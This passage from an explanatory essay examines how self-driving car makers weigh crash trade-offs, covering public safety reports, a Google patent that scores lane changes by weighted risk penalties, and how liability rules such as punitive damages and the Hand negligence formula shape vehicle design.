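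Safety and cybersecurity was the issue most companies discussed, and none discussed fairness or discrimination. More than half of the 238 academic articles in the same review mentioned the trolley problem, but no company described a choice between victims in those terms. Companies wrote about "edge cases" (rare and difficult situations) and about solutions such as slowing down where a parked car might hide a child.

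Nuro came closest to stating a priority. Its small delivery vehicles carry no people, and the company said that in an unavoidable collision they could put human safety before their cargo. That is an easy choice, and rule 7 of the German code would require it. The companies wrote these documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the documents show what they wanted to say in public, and they may have discussed harder choices internally.

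Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until 2016 and later co-founded Aurora, was more specific. He said the cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then things that don't move. This order protects the most vulnerable, but it doesn't settle how much the car should risk harming a passenger to protect a pedestrian. The descriptions of Waymo's system discussed earlier don't settle this either, since they don't rank passengers against people outside the car.

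### A price for each bad event

Patents give more detail about how a company might make such trade-offs. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent granted to Google, describes a car that has stopped behind a large truck and can't see the traffic light properly. The car could see better from the left lane, but moving there creates risks. The software multiplies the size of each bad event by its probability and adds up the results.

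| Bad event | Size | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses other information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

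In the patent's example, full knowledge of the traffic light is worth 100 points. Changing lanes raises the chance of reading the light correctly from 60 to 90 percent, which is worth 30 points. Subtracting the 8 points of risk leaves a score of 22. The car changes lanes because the score is above the threshold of 10. If the car planned to turn right at the light, moving left would interfere with its route, which would add a penalty of 50 points. The score would be −28, and the car would stay behind the truck.

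The figures are only illustrations, but they show how an engineer could set a moral priority with a harmless-looking number while thinking only about navigation. The penalty for a missed turn is 50 points, the same as for a one in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. A car that used these values for all its decisions would accept a risk of up to that size to avoid changing its route.

Google and later Waymo obtained several patents in this family, including Teller and Lombrozo's *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (2022). A patent gives a company rights over an invention but doesn't prove that the company uses it. Google applied for the first one in 2012, long before Waymo adopted its current software, and we can't tell from the formula or the numbers how a Waymo drives today.

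### How liability affects the design

A manufacturer also has to consider how a court will rule after a crash. Martinho and colleagues describe a "liability dilemma" from the legal literature, in which the program that saves the most lives is not the cheapest to defend. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A car is heading for five people and can steer into one bystander, stay on course, or aim for a narrow gap. If it aims for the gap, it has an even chance of hitting no one and otherwise kills all six. Compensation is $5 million per death, and a jury adds $40 million in punitive damages if the software deliberately targeted someone.

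| Movement | Expected deaths | Compensation | Punitive damages | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer into the bystander | 1 | $5 million | $40 million | $45 million |
| Stay on course | 5 | $25 million | none | $25 million |
| Aim for the gap | 3 | $15 million | none | $15 million |

The company pays least if the car aims for the gap, although steering into the bystander would cause fewer deaths. If there were no gap, the company would pay less by staying on course and killing five than by steering into the bystander. Without punitive damages, steering into the bystander would cost the company least and cause the fewest deaths. The conflict between cost and lives saved therefore depends on how severely courts punish a deliberate choice, though Martinho and colleagues caution that the dilemma oversimplifies the law.

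Manufacturers have reason to worry about written trade-offs. In a 1978 case about the Ford Pinto, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The jury had heard evidence that Ford decided against inexpensive changes that would have made the fuel tank safer. Code that ranks a bystander below five other people could look just as bad to a jury.

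Braking in the lane and obeying traffic law is much easier to defend. The car does what the law expects of a driver, nobody can point to a person the software chose to hit, and someone else may have caused the danger by breaking a rule. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies seem to favour a "lowest liability risk design strategy". Intel proposed mathematical rules for assigning fault in advance, and claimed that its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the person ran "super-humanly fast". Toyota aimed for a vehicle that is never responsible for a crash.

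Avoiding responsibility does not always prevent harm, since a driver who hits an overcautious car from behind may be at fault but can still be injured.

German law reduces this incentive in one respect. The keeper of a car, usually its owner or operator, has to compensate victims even if nobody was at fault or the cause was a technical failure. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. German courts don't award punitive damages, so compensation generally rises with the harm, whether or not the software chose its victim. A manufacturer could still face claims that its software was defective, and the constitutional objection to trading lives remains.

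Liability can also punish a company for doing too little. American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company is negligent if

B < P · L

B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. Suppose that slowing down near schools would cost a fleet $1 million a year in lost time and prevent a 20 percent chance of a death, which a court values at $10 million. The expected harm, P times L, is $2 million. This exceeds the $1 million burden, so failing to slow down would be negligent. Similarly, a company whose car stayed in its lane and hit a child could have trouble defending the design if the car could have steered safely into an empty lane next to it.
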